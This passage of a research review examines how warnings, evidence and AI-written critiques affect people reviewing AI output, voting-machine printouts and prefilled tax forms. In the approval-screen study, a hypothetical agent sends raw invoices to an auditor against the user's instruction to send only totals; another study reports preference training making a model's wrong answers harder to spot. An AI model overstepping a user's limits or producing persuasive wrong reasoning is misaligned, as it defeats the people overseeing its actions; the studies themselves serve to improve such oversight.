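which is positive only when $q$ is greater than $h/(g+h)$. A warning that does three times as much harm when wrong as good when right therefore needs a detector that is right more than 75% of the time.

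### The Google DeepMind experiments

Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, measured both benefits and harms. They asked crowd workers whether individual sentences from Gemini's answers were accurate. The answers dated from late 2023 and early 2024, and trained fact-checkers had already determined which sentences were accurate.

The AI checker, a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro, split each sentence into claims, searched the web, picked out quotes, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict. The researchers ran it 50 times on each sentence and used the agreement between valid runs as its confidence. The main results cover the 280 sentences on which its confidence was 62% or lower. It was right on only 60.5% of these, so people had good reason not to follow it blindly.

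There were ten groups, averaging 72 people each. One group worked without the checker, and each of the other nine saw a different selection of its output.

| What people saw | All sentences | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the checker | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and selected quotes | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| The same, plus reasons and verdicts | 69.8% | 86% | about 45% |

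These are the shares of correct judgements. The 45% is calculated from the other figures in its row. (One chart caption in the paper gives 69.3% for people without help, but the statistical results give 67.3%, which also fits the split.)

Reasons and verdicts raised accuracy by about 15 points when the AI was right but lowered it by about 16 when the AI was wrong, which cancelled most of the benefit. The quotes raised accuracy by eight points when the AI was right. When the AI was wrong, people who saw the quotes did slightly better than those without help, though that difference could easily be due to chance.

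A verdict alone did not significantly lower accuracy on cases the AI got wrong. Adding a confidence score to the verdict did significantly lower it, and adding reasons lowered it more. The reasons seem to have made the verdict more persuasive without making it easier to check.

Selecting the quotes also mattered. People who saw only the raw search results scored 68.7%, hardly better than those without help, and took the longest of any group. Another group, who saw one AI argument that the sentence was accurate and another that it wasn't, scored 64.9%, the lowest of all. These arguments didn't make people follow the AI's mistakes, but they didn't help when the AI was right either, perhaps because there was so much to read.

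By these figures, adding reasons and verdicts to the quotes gains about seven points when the AI is right and loses about 19 when it is wrong. Adding them would therefore produce a net gain only if the AI were right at least about three quarters of the time, and the flags in the clinic example are right 27% of the time. This comparison is rough, because "AI wrong" includes inaccurate sentences that the checker passed as well as accurate ones that it rejected, and a warning on a draft usually appears only for a rejection.

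The advantage of quotes is also less certain than it appears in the table. Quotes were the only one of nine forms of help that significantly improved overall accuracy (p = 0.023). If none of the nine had any effect, the chance of at least one result that strong could still be nearly one in five.

In a later round with people from the same pool, the quotes no longer made a significant difference. People without help scored 74.1% on these sentences, about as well as the earlier group with quotes, and the full output, with verdicts and confidence scores, lowered accuracy to 70.0%. Jain and colleagues attribute the change to practice, although the people who returned may also have been better from the start. Either way, a clinician who reviews drafts every day probably resembles the later group more than the earlier one.

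People followed the AI's mistakes despite repeated warnings from the researchers. The tutorial explained that the assistant made mistakes and that they should be critical of it. A note above its output told them to be careful, and a label beside each verdict said that it could be incorrect. Every group with help saw these warnings, so the experiment can't show whether people would have done worse without them. But the general warnings didn't cancel the effect of a specific, well-argued verdict.

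### Written critiques and what followed

OpenAI ran an influential early test of AI-written reasons. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained CriticGPT, a GPT-4-family model, to critique code written by ChatGPT. For most of the training data, contractors hid bugs in the code and then rated each critique partly on whether it identified those bugs.

To test whether CriticGPT helped people, the researchers asked contractors to write their own critiques. These reviewers had a median of five years' experience with Python and took about 50 minutes per program. Some started from a form that already contained CriticGPT's comments, which they could keep, edit or delete.

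Other contractors judged the critiques without knowing who had written them. Reviewers who had CriticGPT's help wrote much more complete critiques than those who worked alone, but they also included more invented bugs and trivial complaints. They included fewer of these than CriticGPT did by itself, so they had removed some of its false comments but not all. They often deleted comments and less often added their own, and their critiques were no more complete than CriticGPT's.

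In another test, CriticGPT examined answers that a first contractor had rated flawless. When it reported a problem, a reviewer who read its critique agreed in 24% of cases that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. Without critiques, a second reviewer gave substantially lower ratings to only 6% of the "flawless" answers. The comparison somewhat favours CriticGPT, because the 24% covers only answers in which it had reported a problem. About three quarters of these critiques didn't convince the reviewer of a serious problem.

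CriticGPT is now old, and current models find far more errors. These experiments also measured how complete and accurate the critiques were, not whether people accepted fewer faulty programs, so they don't give a catch rate.

Later work has looked at whether better models give reasons that are easier to check. Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Justified or Just Convincing?*, asked 19 students to judge AI answers to competition maths problems. The students were right 83.6% of the time when they saw only the answer and 80.9% when they also saw the AI's reasoning. The gap is about four judgements, so it is weak evidence that the reasoning made students less accurate, but there was no sign that it helped.

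The researchers then used language models as judges to compare many more answers. The more accurate a model was, the less its reasoning tended to help the judges tell its right answers from its wrong ones. The problem was mainly with the wrong answers. Training one small model on human preferences made its wrong answers harder to detect from their reasoning. When judges had accepted a wrong grade-school maths answer shown alone, seeing the reasoning led them to reject it 72% of the time before that training and 60% afterwards.

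These were arguments for an answer, whereas a warning is an argument against one. But a false alarm is also a wrong answer with a fluent justification, so the same problem could arise. Rewording the reasoning didn't help the judges, but they did benefit from information outside it, such as the results of a fact-check or a comparison with the model's other attempts at the problem.

A detailed critique may also narrow what reviewers think about. In *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026), four people who rated a conference paper using the same AI critique gave it scores of 5, 5, 5 and 6. The original review scores were 3, 6, 6 and 8. Four people are far too few to establish an effect, but the narrower spread is what one would expect if the critique had determined which issues they considered.

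*Beyond Accuracy* (2026) found a similar result for AI reviewers. Giving them a detailed account of another model's reasoning cut missed errors from 1.4% to zero but raised false alarms from 39% to 60%. Linking each piece of evidence to the option it described reduced false alarms by up to 32 percentage points. People may not respond the same way, but designers can easily add these links.

### Approving an agent's next action

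Evidence is harder to present when the problem began several steps earlier. Suppose a user asks an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. The agent copies the raw invoices into a file and asks permission to send it to the auditor. The recipient is allowed and the file name looks ordinary, so a person who sees only the final request has no reason to refuse it.

Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) tested four ways of presenting such requests in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*. Eighty unpaid volunteers, 20 for each interface, made 12 decisions each. Half of the requests broke the user's instructions.

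| What the approval screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 s |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 s |
| The details, the user's instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 s |
| The same facts, arranged around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 s |

The last screen quoted the user's original restriction and described the combined effect of the earlier steps and the proposed action. In the invoice example, it stated that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and that sending it would give the auditor those rows. It highlighted the supporting steps, which people could open to check. It gave no verdict, so people had to compare the effect with the restriction themselves.

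Most of the improvement came from giving people the facts. Showing them the full log instead of the bare prompt cut unsafe approvals from 66 to 39 out of 120. Rearranging the same facts cut them further, to 29, but this second effect is uncertain. After adjusting for differences between tasks and people, the estimated fall was 7.9 percentage points, with a 95% interval from a fall of 19.7 to a rise of 3.8. People also decided about five seconds faster with the rearranged version.

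The arrangement made no difference when the violation depended on a connection across several steps. People approved seven of 30 such requests with either screen. Hossain and colleagues suggest that one sentence may be too short to convey a long chain of events, and that a diagram or step-by-step account might work better.

People also became a little more reluctant to approve harmless requests, which matters more when unsafe ones are rare. If 50 of 1,000 requests were unsafe and people behaved as they did in the study, the last screen would prevent about 15 unsafe approvals compared with the bare prompt. It would also add four to five hours of reading and lead people to refuse about 55 more harmless requests. They might also read less carefully over time, since people tire of approval prompts.

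### The cost of checking

The effort of checking could explain why evidence often works better than reasons. The harder an output is to check, the more tempting it is for a busy reviewer to simply accept it. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, tested this idea in five experiments with 731 people.

Participants had to pick the true exit of a maze from four options. A simulated AI suggested one and was right 80% of the time. Some participants also saw the AI's route to that exit, either drawn on the maze or written as directions ("left, up, right"). When the suggestion was wrong, the route went through a wall, so anyone who traced it could find the mistake.

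The drawn route made people less likely to accept a wrong exit on the largest mazes, but it made no clear difference on small and medium ones. Written directions for the same route took more effort to follow and worked no better than the bare suggestion. In a test with 15 people, the route turned blue where it crossed a wall, and nobody accepted a wrong exit. People also accepted fewer wrong exits when each correct maze earned them 50 cents instead of one cent.

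*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok, 2023) also argues, more generally, that an explanation helps only if it lets a person verify the answer, and that most tasks don't allow easy verification, however good the explanation is. This fits the approval study, where the log and the rearranged screen contained the same facts but people had to do more work to connect the steps in the log. An argument from an AI checker might help less than a quote for the same reason, because people have to check the argument itself but can compare a quote directly with the sentence under review.

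People are more willing to look at evidence when it is close at hand. In *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026), 208 people saw an AI's verdicts on disputed claims, with two source documents one click away on the same screen. 64% of the participants opened both documents for every claim they assessed. In earlier studies cited in the paper, the sources were external links, and people clicked on them only 10% to 28% of the time.

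Adding a written explanation to the AI's verdict reduced the share of people who opened all the evidence from 83% to 55% or 57%, depending on the kind of explanation. But people given an explanation didn't accept significantly more wrong verdicts. They accepted 32% or 39%, compared with 36% for people without one. Some people may have found what they needed in the explanation or in a single document. Everyone saw the AI's verdict, so the experiment doesn't show how people would have done with the evidence alone.

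### Results that cost doesn't explain

In two studies of web agents, making answers easier to check mostly helped people finish sooner rather than catch more errors, which suggests that effort may not be the main obstacle. *HANSEL* (Zhang, Hwang and Nam, 2026) describes a tool that reopens the web pages an agent relied on, with its searches and filters still in place and the relevant parts highlighted. In a test with 14 people, the tool cut the average time for tasks they got right from 168 to 130 seconds. When the agent's answer was wrong, people submitted the right one in 19 of 28 cases with the tool and 17 of 28 without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

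Their average confidence rose from 4.8 to 6.1 out of 7. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues found much the same with their checklist interface. People seem to have finished early instead of using the saved effort to check more.

The DeepMind experiments don't fit neatly either. Quotes improved accuracy and may have made each minute of checking more productive, but they didn't shorten the review. People who saw them took longer per sentence than people without help. The researchers also offered some people a bonus equal to their hourly pay if they reached 80% accuracy. Unlike the bonus for solving mazes, it didn't stop people who saw the AI's reasons and verdicts from following its mistakes.

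Sometimes people make the effort but check the wrong thing. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 participants ran tests and inspected an agent's output but never produced the one piece of evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect. They were about equally confident on every task, though their success at finding defects varied a lot. The Greek teachers are also a difficult case, because they had a list of right and wrong answers beside the work and still left much of the grading error uncorrected.

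Making a check easier therefore seems to help most when the check can prove the output wrong. In the maze, following the route always exposed a mistake because the researchers designed it that way. A real detector may show a genuine quote that has nothing to do with the error, or leave out the page that matters. The software in *HANSEL* used GPT-5.4 to choose which pages to show and found 86% of the pages that human annotators considered necessary, so someone who checks only the selected pages may never see the others.

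For the clinic, the safest warning about a dose would show "10 mg" from the draft beside "5 mg" from the medication list, with the date of the entry and a link to recent prescriptions. A warning about the advice to wait a week could show the patient's sentence about chest pain next to the clinic's rule on same-day appointments. A warning about an omission could show the hospital letter's instruction to the patient to stop a drug. A verdict alone is enough for an appointment on 31 April, because the clinician can confirm the mistake without opening anything.

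Sometimes the detector finds no evidence for or against a claim. If the draft mentions a normal blood test and the detector can't find one, "No blood test found in this clinic's records since January" is a better warning than "This claim is false". It shows which records the detector searched, and the clinician may know that the patient had the test at another hospital.

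## What do ballots show about warnings before a final submission?

Millions of people have voted on machines that warn them about errors that are easy to detect and quick to confirm. Far fewer people lost their votes where a scanner could detect a spoiled ballot while the voter was still there to fix it. But no scanner can detect a valid vote for a candidate the voter didn't choose. When researchers made voting machines record such votes, most voters missed them, and reminders alone helped only a little. Voters caught the errors much more often when they also had a written list to check the ballot against.

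A literature review published by NIST (2023), the US standards agency, describes two reasons to check a ballot before casting it. Voters may find a mark they got wrong, and they can confirm that a machine-printed ballot reflects their choices. Some of the evidence on warnings concerns voters' own mistakes, and some concerns errors in machine-printed ballots.

### Votes that a scanner can tell are void

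An overvote is a contest in which the voter marked too many candidates, so the vote is void. An undervote is a contest with fewer marks than the rules allow, often none. The residual vote rate is the share of ballots with either problem in a given contest. *Election Technology and Voting Experiences in 2008* describes research that uses these votes as a proxy for how easy voting equipment is to use.

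Blank contests are a rough proxy for voter error, because many people leave a contest blank on purpose. Overvotes are a better measure. Norden and Iyer, in *Design Deficiencies and Lost Votes*, describe them as almost always unintentional.

Some scanners check each ballot as the voter feeds it in at the polling place. If a contest has too many marks, the scanner warns the voter, who can take the ballot back and correct it. The scanner detects the error with a simple rule that counts marks. A scanner at a central office can apply the same rule, but the voter is no longer there to correct the ballot.

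### Florida in 2000

Florida's counties used both arrangements in the 2000 presidential election. George W. Bush officially won the state by 537 votes. In *The Wrong Man is President!*, Mebane analysed data from an inspection of the state's uncounted ballots. The table covers ballots with a mark for either Bush or Al Gore and at least one other mark for president. It leaves out ballots marked for both men and ballots on which voters also wrote in the name of the candidate they had marked.

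| Counties with optical scanners | Overvotes per 1,000 certified Bush votes | Overvotes per 1,000 certified Gore votes |
|---|---|---|
| Scanned at the polling place, mostly with a working warning | 1 | 2 |
| Scanned at the polling place, with the warning off or apparently faulty (Escambia and Columbia) | 10 | 59 |
| Scanned centrally, candidates in one column (Lake) | 14 | 40 |
| Scanned centrally, candidates in two columns | 34 | 79 |

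Officials in Escambia had switched the warning off. In Columbia, the warning seems not to have worked in many precincts, although officials still believed years later that it had been on throughout the county. These two counties produced 3,683 of the overvotes, more than the 3,008 from all the other counties that scanned at the polling place combined. Manatee County had also switched its warning off. Its overvote rate was lower than Escambia's or Columbia's, but well above the typical rate for polling-place scanners.

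The comparison may be confounded, because nobody assigned the machines to counties at random. A county that bought scanners with warnings may also have had clearer ballots, better-trained poll workers or more experienced voters. Layout could matter a lot, since the table shows that among counties that scanned centrally, overvotes were about twice as common where the list of candidates ran into a second column.

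One county's elections supervisor blamed spoiled ballots on voters' "stupidity". Mebane doubts that voters were any stupider where poll workers gave no warnings. That is a fair reply, but voters differed between counties in other ways, and voting problems in Florida fell disproportionately on Black voters and Democrats.

Escambia is a better comparison because its scanners could give the warning but didn't. Its results were about as bad as those in Lake, where no voter could have received a warning. This suggests that the warning made the difference, rather than the scanner or where officials counted the ballots. The gap is about tenfold for Bush and thirtyfold for Gore, so confounding could explain some of it, but probably not most.

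Florida later replaced its punch cards and central scanners. Mebane quotes an analysis of the 2002 election that found the change "dramatically reduced" both overvotes and undervotes. Comparing Florida before and after the change removes many of the fixed differences between counties. However, some counties switched to touch screens instead of scanners, and Florida voters had heard about spoiled ballots after the 2000 election.

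Not every overvote reflects a real choice, so Mebane used the Senate votes on the same ballots to estimate how many did. People who marked only Gore usually voted for the Democrat for Senate. If people who marked Gore and someone else voted for the Democrat just as often, they were probably Gore supporters who had made a mistake. The less often they did, the more of the marks he treated as random.

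He concludes that Florida discarded more than 50,000 votes meant for Bush or Gore, and that Gore would have won by more than 30,000 if the whole state had used polling-place scanners. The estimate of Gore's margin depends on how much of the gap between counties came from the equipment.

### An unclear message in New York

A scanner can detect every overvote without getting voters to correct them. New York first voted on optical scanners in 2010, after using lever machines that made overvotes impossible. Norden and Iyer estimate that about 20,000 people lost their vote for governor to overvoting, and that voters cast 50,000 to 60,000 overvotes across all contests.

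Federal law required voting equipment to tell voters about an overvote, explain its effect and give them a chance to correct it. Before the election, civil rights groups sued over New York's overvote message, arguing that it would confuse voters and make them more likely to cast the invalid ballot than to fix it. The state later agreed to new wording, which it hoped to introduce by November 2012. The new message includes both the problem ("you have filled in too many ovals") and the consequence ("your vote will not count").

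Norden and Iyer expected the new wording to reduce overvotes significantly. Their figures can't be used to estimate the reduction, because they include no comparable group of voters who saw a clear message. Besides the confusing message, the ballot's layout also caused overvotes. New York held two US Senate elections on the same ballot that year, with the candidates for Kirsten Gillibrand's seat listed over two rows and those for Chuck Schumer's seat in one. In New York City, the contest with two rows had more than twice as many overvotes. The same people voted in both contests, on the same scanners and with the same warning, so this comparison is better evidence about layout than the study has about wording.

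The lost votes were concentrated among people who may have found the message hardest to understand. Rates were exceptionally high in immigrant neighbourhoods such as Chinatown and Jackson Heights. About one in 100 Black and Hispanic voters in the city lost their vote for governor, more than twice the rate for non-Hispanic white voters.

### When the scanner is wrong

The highest rates in New York probably had a different cause. Overvotes made up 0.9% of votes for governor in the Bronx as a whole, but close to 40% in two election districts in the South Bronx. The six worst districts in the city all voted at one polling place, in the Port Morris neighbourhood.

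It is more plausible that the scanner reported overvotes voters hadn't made than that voters in one building were 40 times as careless as those in the rest of the borough. Norden and Iyer note that a machine or procedural error can produce false overvotes, and that these could be checked against the paper ballots. New York law allowed such checks only in very limited circumstances. If the scanner was at fault, a clearer message wouldn't have helped, because a voter who took the ballot back would have found nothing to correct.

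Wisconsin examined its ballots from the November 2020 election, in which some scanners had read a heavy crease across the write-in space as an extra mark. The creases came from folded absentee ballots, which election inspectors fed into the scanners without the voters present. A screen warned the inspectors of an overvote. The rules required them to take the ballot back, examine it and make a corrected copy if the vote was valid. *Update on Training Procedures, County Clerk Outreach, and ImageCast Evolution Overvote Data* (Wolfe, 2021) reports that inspectors used the override function instead.

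Pressing override accepted the scanner's mistaken reading instead of correcting it, so a valid vote became void. Staff at the state's elections commission found 724 such overvotes on 723 ballots in seven counties, but no sign that they had changed the result of any contest.

| Cause of the overvotes that staff found | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Crease in the paper | 724 | 62% |
| Voter had marked too many candidates | 376 | 32% |
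| Other, such as ink soaking through | 72 | 6% |

Only about a third of these overvotes were real. The count leaves out every ballot that a voter or an inspector corrected, so this fraction doesn't measure the warning's precision. But it does show what happened to the false alarms that inspectors didn't examine.

This case resembles the clinic more than the Florida case does. The inspectors were handling other people's ballots, one after another, and had to stop and do extra work at each warning. Overrides are also common in medicine and other fields. The commission responded with more training and changed the detector. All scanners of this model must now ignore the write-in space and read only the oval beside it. Twelve other counties had already set theirs up that way, so creases in the write-in space could not cause overvotes there.

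Warnings about undervotes have a more basic problem, because the voter may have left the contest blank on purpose. Many electronic voting systems show blank contests in red on a summary screen. *Was Alvin Greene picked by voters trying to eliminate errors* (2010) describes a study with 45 participants, many of whom badly wanted to get rid of the "error", and some changed their votes. A person who votes in a contest they meant to skip, just to clear a red message, has made a commission error.

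### Altered review screens

Checking the vote a machine has recorded is the closest parallel to reviewing an AI's output. If faulty or malicious software switches a vote from one candidate to another, the ballot is still valid, so a scanner won't flag it. Researchers have changed votes on purpose to find out whether voters notice. These changes are seeded errors, and the share of voters who notice them is close to a catch rate.

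In *The Usability of Electronic Voting Machines*, Everett (2007) altered the final review screen of an electronic voting machine without warning participants that it might be wrong. In one experiment, the screen added or left out two or eight whole contests, and 17 of 53 people (32%) noticed. In the next, it changed one, two or eight of the voter's choices to another candidate or to none, and 37 of 100 people noticed.

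People were not significantly more likely to notice eight changed votes than one. The time they spent on the screen mattered much more, and most of those who missed the changes had spent very little time there. Yet in the second experiment, 95% said they had checked their ballot somewhat or very carefully.

Some participants chose their own candidates, while others voted from a list, known as a slate, that told them whom to choose. The slate made a large difference:

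| | Noticed when choosing freely | Noticed with a full slate |
|---|---|---|
| Contests added or removed | 12% | 52% |
| Votes changed | 18% | 60% |

Campbell and Byrne (2009), in *Now Do Voters Notice Review Screen Anomalies?*, then tested whether a warning would help. They told people before voting, and again on the review screen, to check that the screen was accurate. They also redesigned the screen, adding each candidate's party and highlighting undervotes in bright red-orange. In a talk on the study, Byrne reported that 50% of voters noticed the anomalies.

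The share of people who missed the changes was 50%, compared with 65% in Everett's two experiments combined, a relative drop of a bit less than a quarter. This is about as large as the reduction from the general notice in Vicente and Matute's last two experiments. But the figures come from separate studies, and the redesign may explain some or all of the drop. A party label makes a switched vote easier to spot, and the red highlight would draw attention to a missing vote.

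### Altered printed ballots

Many US voters now use a ballot-marking device, a touch-screen machine that prints their choices on paper. This printout is the official ballot, which the voter then carries to a scanner. The voter's last chance to find an error is therefore just before scanning.

In *Can Voters Detect Malicious Manipulation of Ballot Marking Devices?*, Bernhard, McDonald and colleagues set up realistic polling places in two Michigan libraries, where 241 people voted on real machines in 13 contests from a recent local ballot. The machines changed one contest on every printout. An observer noted who looked at the printout for at least two seconds, and poll workers recorded who reported a problem.

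| Prompt | People | Looked at the printout | Reported the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91 | 40% | 7% |
| Sign above the scanner | 30 | 13% | 7% |
| Spoken reminder before voting | 30 | 47% | 7% |
| At the scanner: "the paper ballot is the official record of your vote" | 25 | 92% | 16% |
| At the scanner: "Have you carefully reviewed each selection on your printed ballot?" | 31 | 39% | 13% |
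| Slate, plus the statement about the official record | 13 | 100% | 38% |
| Slate, plus the question about reviewing | 21 | 95% | 86% |

The sign and the early reminder did not increase reporting, and 11 of the 30 people who passed the sign never noticed it. The two spoken prompts at the scanner together had a reporting rate of 14% (8 of 56 people), about twice the rate without a prompt, but the sample is too small to be sure that they helped. Only a slate combined with the question significantly increased reporting.

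The question did much better than the statement with a slate, but slightly worse without one. The groups are also small, so the evidence for any particular wording is weak, as is the evidence that a reviewer should have to answer something instead of just hearing it.

The early reminder and the prompts at the scanner differed in wording as well as timing, so the experiment doesn't isolate timing either. But the result fits the idea that a warning should come when there is something to check, since voters who heard the early reminder still had to choose candidates in 13 contests before they had a printout.

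### Looking and finding

Kortum, Byrne and Whitmore (2020) argued in *Voter Verification of BMD Ballots Is a Two-Part Question* that studies like these combine two separate failures. Some voters never look at the paper, and others look but miss the change. The researchers had 108 people vote from a slate and then gave them altered printouts. Half of the conditions included on-screen reminders before and after voting, and spoken reminders before voting and after printing.

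With the reminders, 44% of people examined the printout, compared with 2% without them. Of the 25 people who examined it, 19 (76%) found at least one change. If the two groups were equal in size, about a third of the people who got reminders found a change, and almost nobody in the other group did. The ballot's length also mattered, as people examined 33% of printouts with five contests but only 14% of those with 40.

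The paper concludes that most voters can find errors but most don't try. The Michigan results support this only for people with a slate. Among participants without one, 89 looked at the printout and 18 reported an error, a ratio of 20%. Among those with a slate, 33 looked and 23 reported an error, a ratio of 70%, which is close to the 76% in Kortum's experiment, where everyone had a slate.

The catch rate is the share of people who look multiplied by the share of those who find the error. For the statement about the official record, without a slate, that is roughly

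$$0.92 \times 0.17 \approx 0.16.$$

The prompt got almost everyone to look, but most of them still missed the error. A two-second glance counts as looking, but it is too short to check 13 contests from memory. A slate helps people who look to notice errors, because it gives them something to compare the paper with. It may also have made them more careful, because the researchers had assigned them candidates they didn't know. Eight of the 34 people with slates voted for other candidates, and only one of them noticed the error.

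Kortum, Byrne and colleagues (2022), in *Can Voters Detect Errors on Their Printed Ballots?*, found that people can catch almost every changed vote. They told 64 people that their job was to find any differences between the printout and their votes, and let them keep their slates. The design implies 224 changed votes in total. People caught all but three of them, or almost 99%, and wrongly flagged one unchanged vote.

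Such thorough checking took people an average of 57 seconds for a ballot with five contests and nearly four minutes for one with 40. They also knew that finding errors was their only task, as it was for the transcriptionists who corrected dictated medical notes. A warning beside a send button is unlikely to make someone who wants to finish check as thoroughly.

Observations of real elections suggest that most voters don't check their printed ballots carefully. In *Why voters should mark ballots by hand*, Appel describes how researchers watched a polling place and found that half of the voters didn't inspect their printouts. The other half looked for an average of 3.9 seconds at a ballot with 18 contests. In Georgia, the Atlanta Journal-Constitution reports that fewer than half of the more than 4,000 voters observed in 39 precincts checked their printed ballots. Yet in the survey for CEIR's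 *Confidence in Georgia 2020-21 Elections*, 90% of voters who had used the machines said they had double-checked theirs. Reviewers may also overstate how often they check AI drafts when their organisation asks them.

### What a few reports can reveal

Even a low catch rate can expose an error that a machine repeats. Bernhard and colleagues worked out how many voters would complain if someone rigged the machines to reverse an election. Let $m$ be the reported margin of victory as a share of all votes. Moving one vote from one candidate to the other changes the margin by two votes, so the attacker needs altered votes on $m/2$ of the ballots to get past the voters. If voters catch and correct a share $d$ of the altered ballots, the attacker has to alter $m/(2(1-d))$ of all ballots, and the share of voters who report a problem is

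$$\frac{m\,d}{2(1-d)}.$$

With a margin of 0.5% and the 6.6% reporting rate that the study found without prompts, fewer than one voter in 5,000 would complain, and officials could easily dismiss them as a few confused people. At the 86% rate of the best group, one voter in 67 would complain. Some voters would dismiss the discrepancy themselves. Of the 44 participants who described one in the exit survey, five thought it might have been their own mistake.

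A language model that makes the same mistake in hundreds of drafts could be exposed in the same way if clinicians report the errors they fix and someone counts the reports. Otherwise, each clinician who notices the mistake fixes only one draft.

### Errors that only the voter can recognise

Ballot warnings don't catch a valid vote for a candidate the voter didn't intend to choose. In Palm Beach County, Florida, the confusing "butterfly ballot" led more than 2,000 people to vote for Pat Buchanan when they meant to vote for Gore. That was nearly four times Bush's official margin in the state. A ballot with a single mark for Buchanan is valid, so even the best scanner in the state would have accepted it without a warning.

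A detector could look for unusual patterns instead. In the Michigan study, several people who had voted for one party throughout noticed the changed vote because it was for another party. Software could flag a lone vote like that, but it would also flag voters who split their vote on purpose, because it has no record of what each voter intended.

A clinic has an advantage here because its medication list serves the same purpose as the slate, and software is allowed to read it. But if the clinician agreed a new dose with the patient by phone and hasn't recorded it, a draft with the old dose will match the list, so the software will miss the error and only the clinician can recognise it.

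## What do warnings in forms and medical orders show?

Software can check entries on many forms against existing information, though a voting machine can't do this because it has no record of what the voter intended. A tax authority may already have a salary figure from the employer, and a patient's record lists age and medicines. Warnings that use such information reduce errors, usually by modest amounts. In a study of almost 40,000 visits to Kenyan clinics, clinicians who received AI warnings made 10% to 32% fewer errors, depending on the type of error. Stronger barriers have sometimes backfired. One made taxpayers less likely to correct a wrong figure, and another delayed urgent treatment for four patients.

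### Refusing an entry or questioning it

A form can reject a suspicious entry or ask the person to confirm it. *USHER* (Chen, Chen and colleagues) gives the example of a record that lists a patient as both male and pregnant, which a form might reject. A record of a pregnant 60-year-old is very unlikely but could be true, so it should only get a warning.

A form that rejects a true entry pushes people to enter something else. *How Users Employ Workarounds in Software Forms* (2025) describes a test in which 15 people had to enter records that didn't fit the forms. The researchers graded each workaround by how much of the original information it lost. An altered entry passes the form's checks, so nobody reading the database later can tell that anything is missing.

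Experts usually write these checks by hand, which takes time, and the checks cover only the combinations the experts think of. Chen's system, Usher, learns from old forms which answers tend to go together. After a clerk completes a new form, Usher estimates how likely each answer is to be wrong, given all the others, and repeats the questions with the most doubtful answers. If the second answer differs from the first, someone checks the original.

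A simplified version for one question shows how this works. Let $\lambda$ be the rate at which clerks make mistakes and $k$ the number of possible answers, and assume that a clerk who makes a mistake picks an answer at random. Let $p$ be the probability that the entered answer is the right one, judging only by the rest of the form. The probability that the clerk made a mistake is then

$$\frac{\lambda/k}{\lambda/k + (1-\lambda)\,p}.$$

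If 5% of entries are mistakes and there are ten possible answers, an entry found on half of similar forms has a 1% chance of being a mistake, compared with 84% for an entry found on only one in 1,000.

Chen and colleagues tested Usher on a 15-question political survey and a nine-question intake form from an HIV clinic in Tanzania, simulating clerks who got 5% of answers wrong. Asking three questions again covered every error in more than 80% of forms. The traditional safeguard, double entry, means typing the whole form twice and comparing the results. Usher needed only a fifth to a third as much retyping.

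These results are probably optimistic. At a 5% error rate, about 63% of nine-question forms contain no errors, and it isn't clear whether the 80% includes them. No real clerks took part, so the test measured which questions the system would ask again, but not whether people would correct their answers. The simulated mistakes were also random, whereas a real clerk might choose a wrong answer that is similar to the right one and looks less out of place.

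Usher can only find errors that look unusual, so it would miss a wrong dose that is common among similar patients.

### Prefilled tax returns

Checking a prefilled tax return is much like checking an AI's draft. The tax authority fills in what it knows from employers and banks, and the taxpayer, who is legally responsible for the return, has to correct any mistakes before submitting it.

In *Do Behavioral Nudges in Prepopulated Tax Forms Affect Compliance?*, Fonseca and Grimshaw (2017) had 554 UK taxpayers complete a return for an invented person with two sources of self-employment income. Some prepopulated forms left out one of the two amounts, and others counted one twice. Participants kept the income left after tax and fines, and knew the chance of an audit was at most 10%.

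| Prefilled income | Addition to the form | Correct returns |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 68% |
| Correct | None | 73% |
| Too high | None | 39% |
| Too low | None | 46% |
| Too low | Box to tick before editing the amount | 30% |
| Too low | Message that was always visible | 46% |
| Too low | Same message, only after a low entry | 57% |

These percentages follow from the paper's regression results and cover only the amounts that the researchers could verify.

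Prefilling the correct amount raised the share of people who entered the right self-employment income from 75% to 99%. But prefilling caused problems when the amount was wrong.

The "too high" form provides the best evidence of careless acceptance, because people had no reason to leave the mistake in place. Accepting it cost them about £5 in a task that paid just under £30 on average. Even so, 40% of the group declared too much. Most of them, about a third of the whole group, had left the prefilled amount unchanged and paid extra tax as a result, although the profile they were working from listed the right amounts. That fits the earlier estimate that reviewers catch between 30% and 80% of errors without a warning.

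When the prefilled income was too low, people could profit by leaving it uncorrected. Of the 43 people who declared too little on the form without additions, only 15 had accepted the wrong amount and been honest elsewhere. The rest seem to have cheated on purpose, so a message about possible mistakes is unlikely to change their minds.

The tick box made things worse because it made correcting the amount harder than accepting it. People had to tick it before they could edit the prefilled income, and again to confirm the new figure. Those who still got everything right took 56 seconds longer than people who did so without the box. Crowd workers in Beck's study also let more errors through when rejecting a claim took an extra step.

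The message told people that most taxpayers in their position entered more than 40,000 (in the experiment's currency) and that lower amounts were more likely to lead to an audit. Showing it to everyone made no difference to the share of correct returns. When it appeared only after someone entered less than 40,000, the share rose from 46% to 57%, but the increase could be due to chance. The average amount people declared rose significantly, from 49,456 to 55,660.

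This is some evidence that a targeted flag works better than a general notice, but the targeted message had two advantages that most flags lack. It mentioned audits, so it may have worked by frightening cheats rather than by helping careless people. The researchers also knew the true income and set the threshold below it, so nobody who entered the right amount saw a warning. Fonseca and Grimshaw point out that a real tax authority would find it hard to write an equally specific message.

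*How choice architecture can promote and undermine tax compliance* describes a similar experiment in which some people had to confirm that each amount was accurate. Confirmation helped only when the prefilled return overstated the tax due, which suggests that it can work when people would want to correct the error if they noticed it. This is also the more relevant case for AI drafts, because a clinician gains nothing from sending the wrong dose.

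### Orders for the wrong patient

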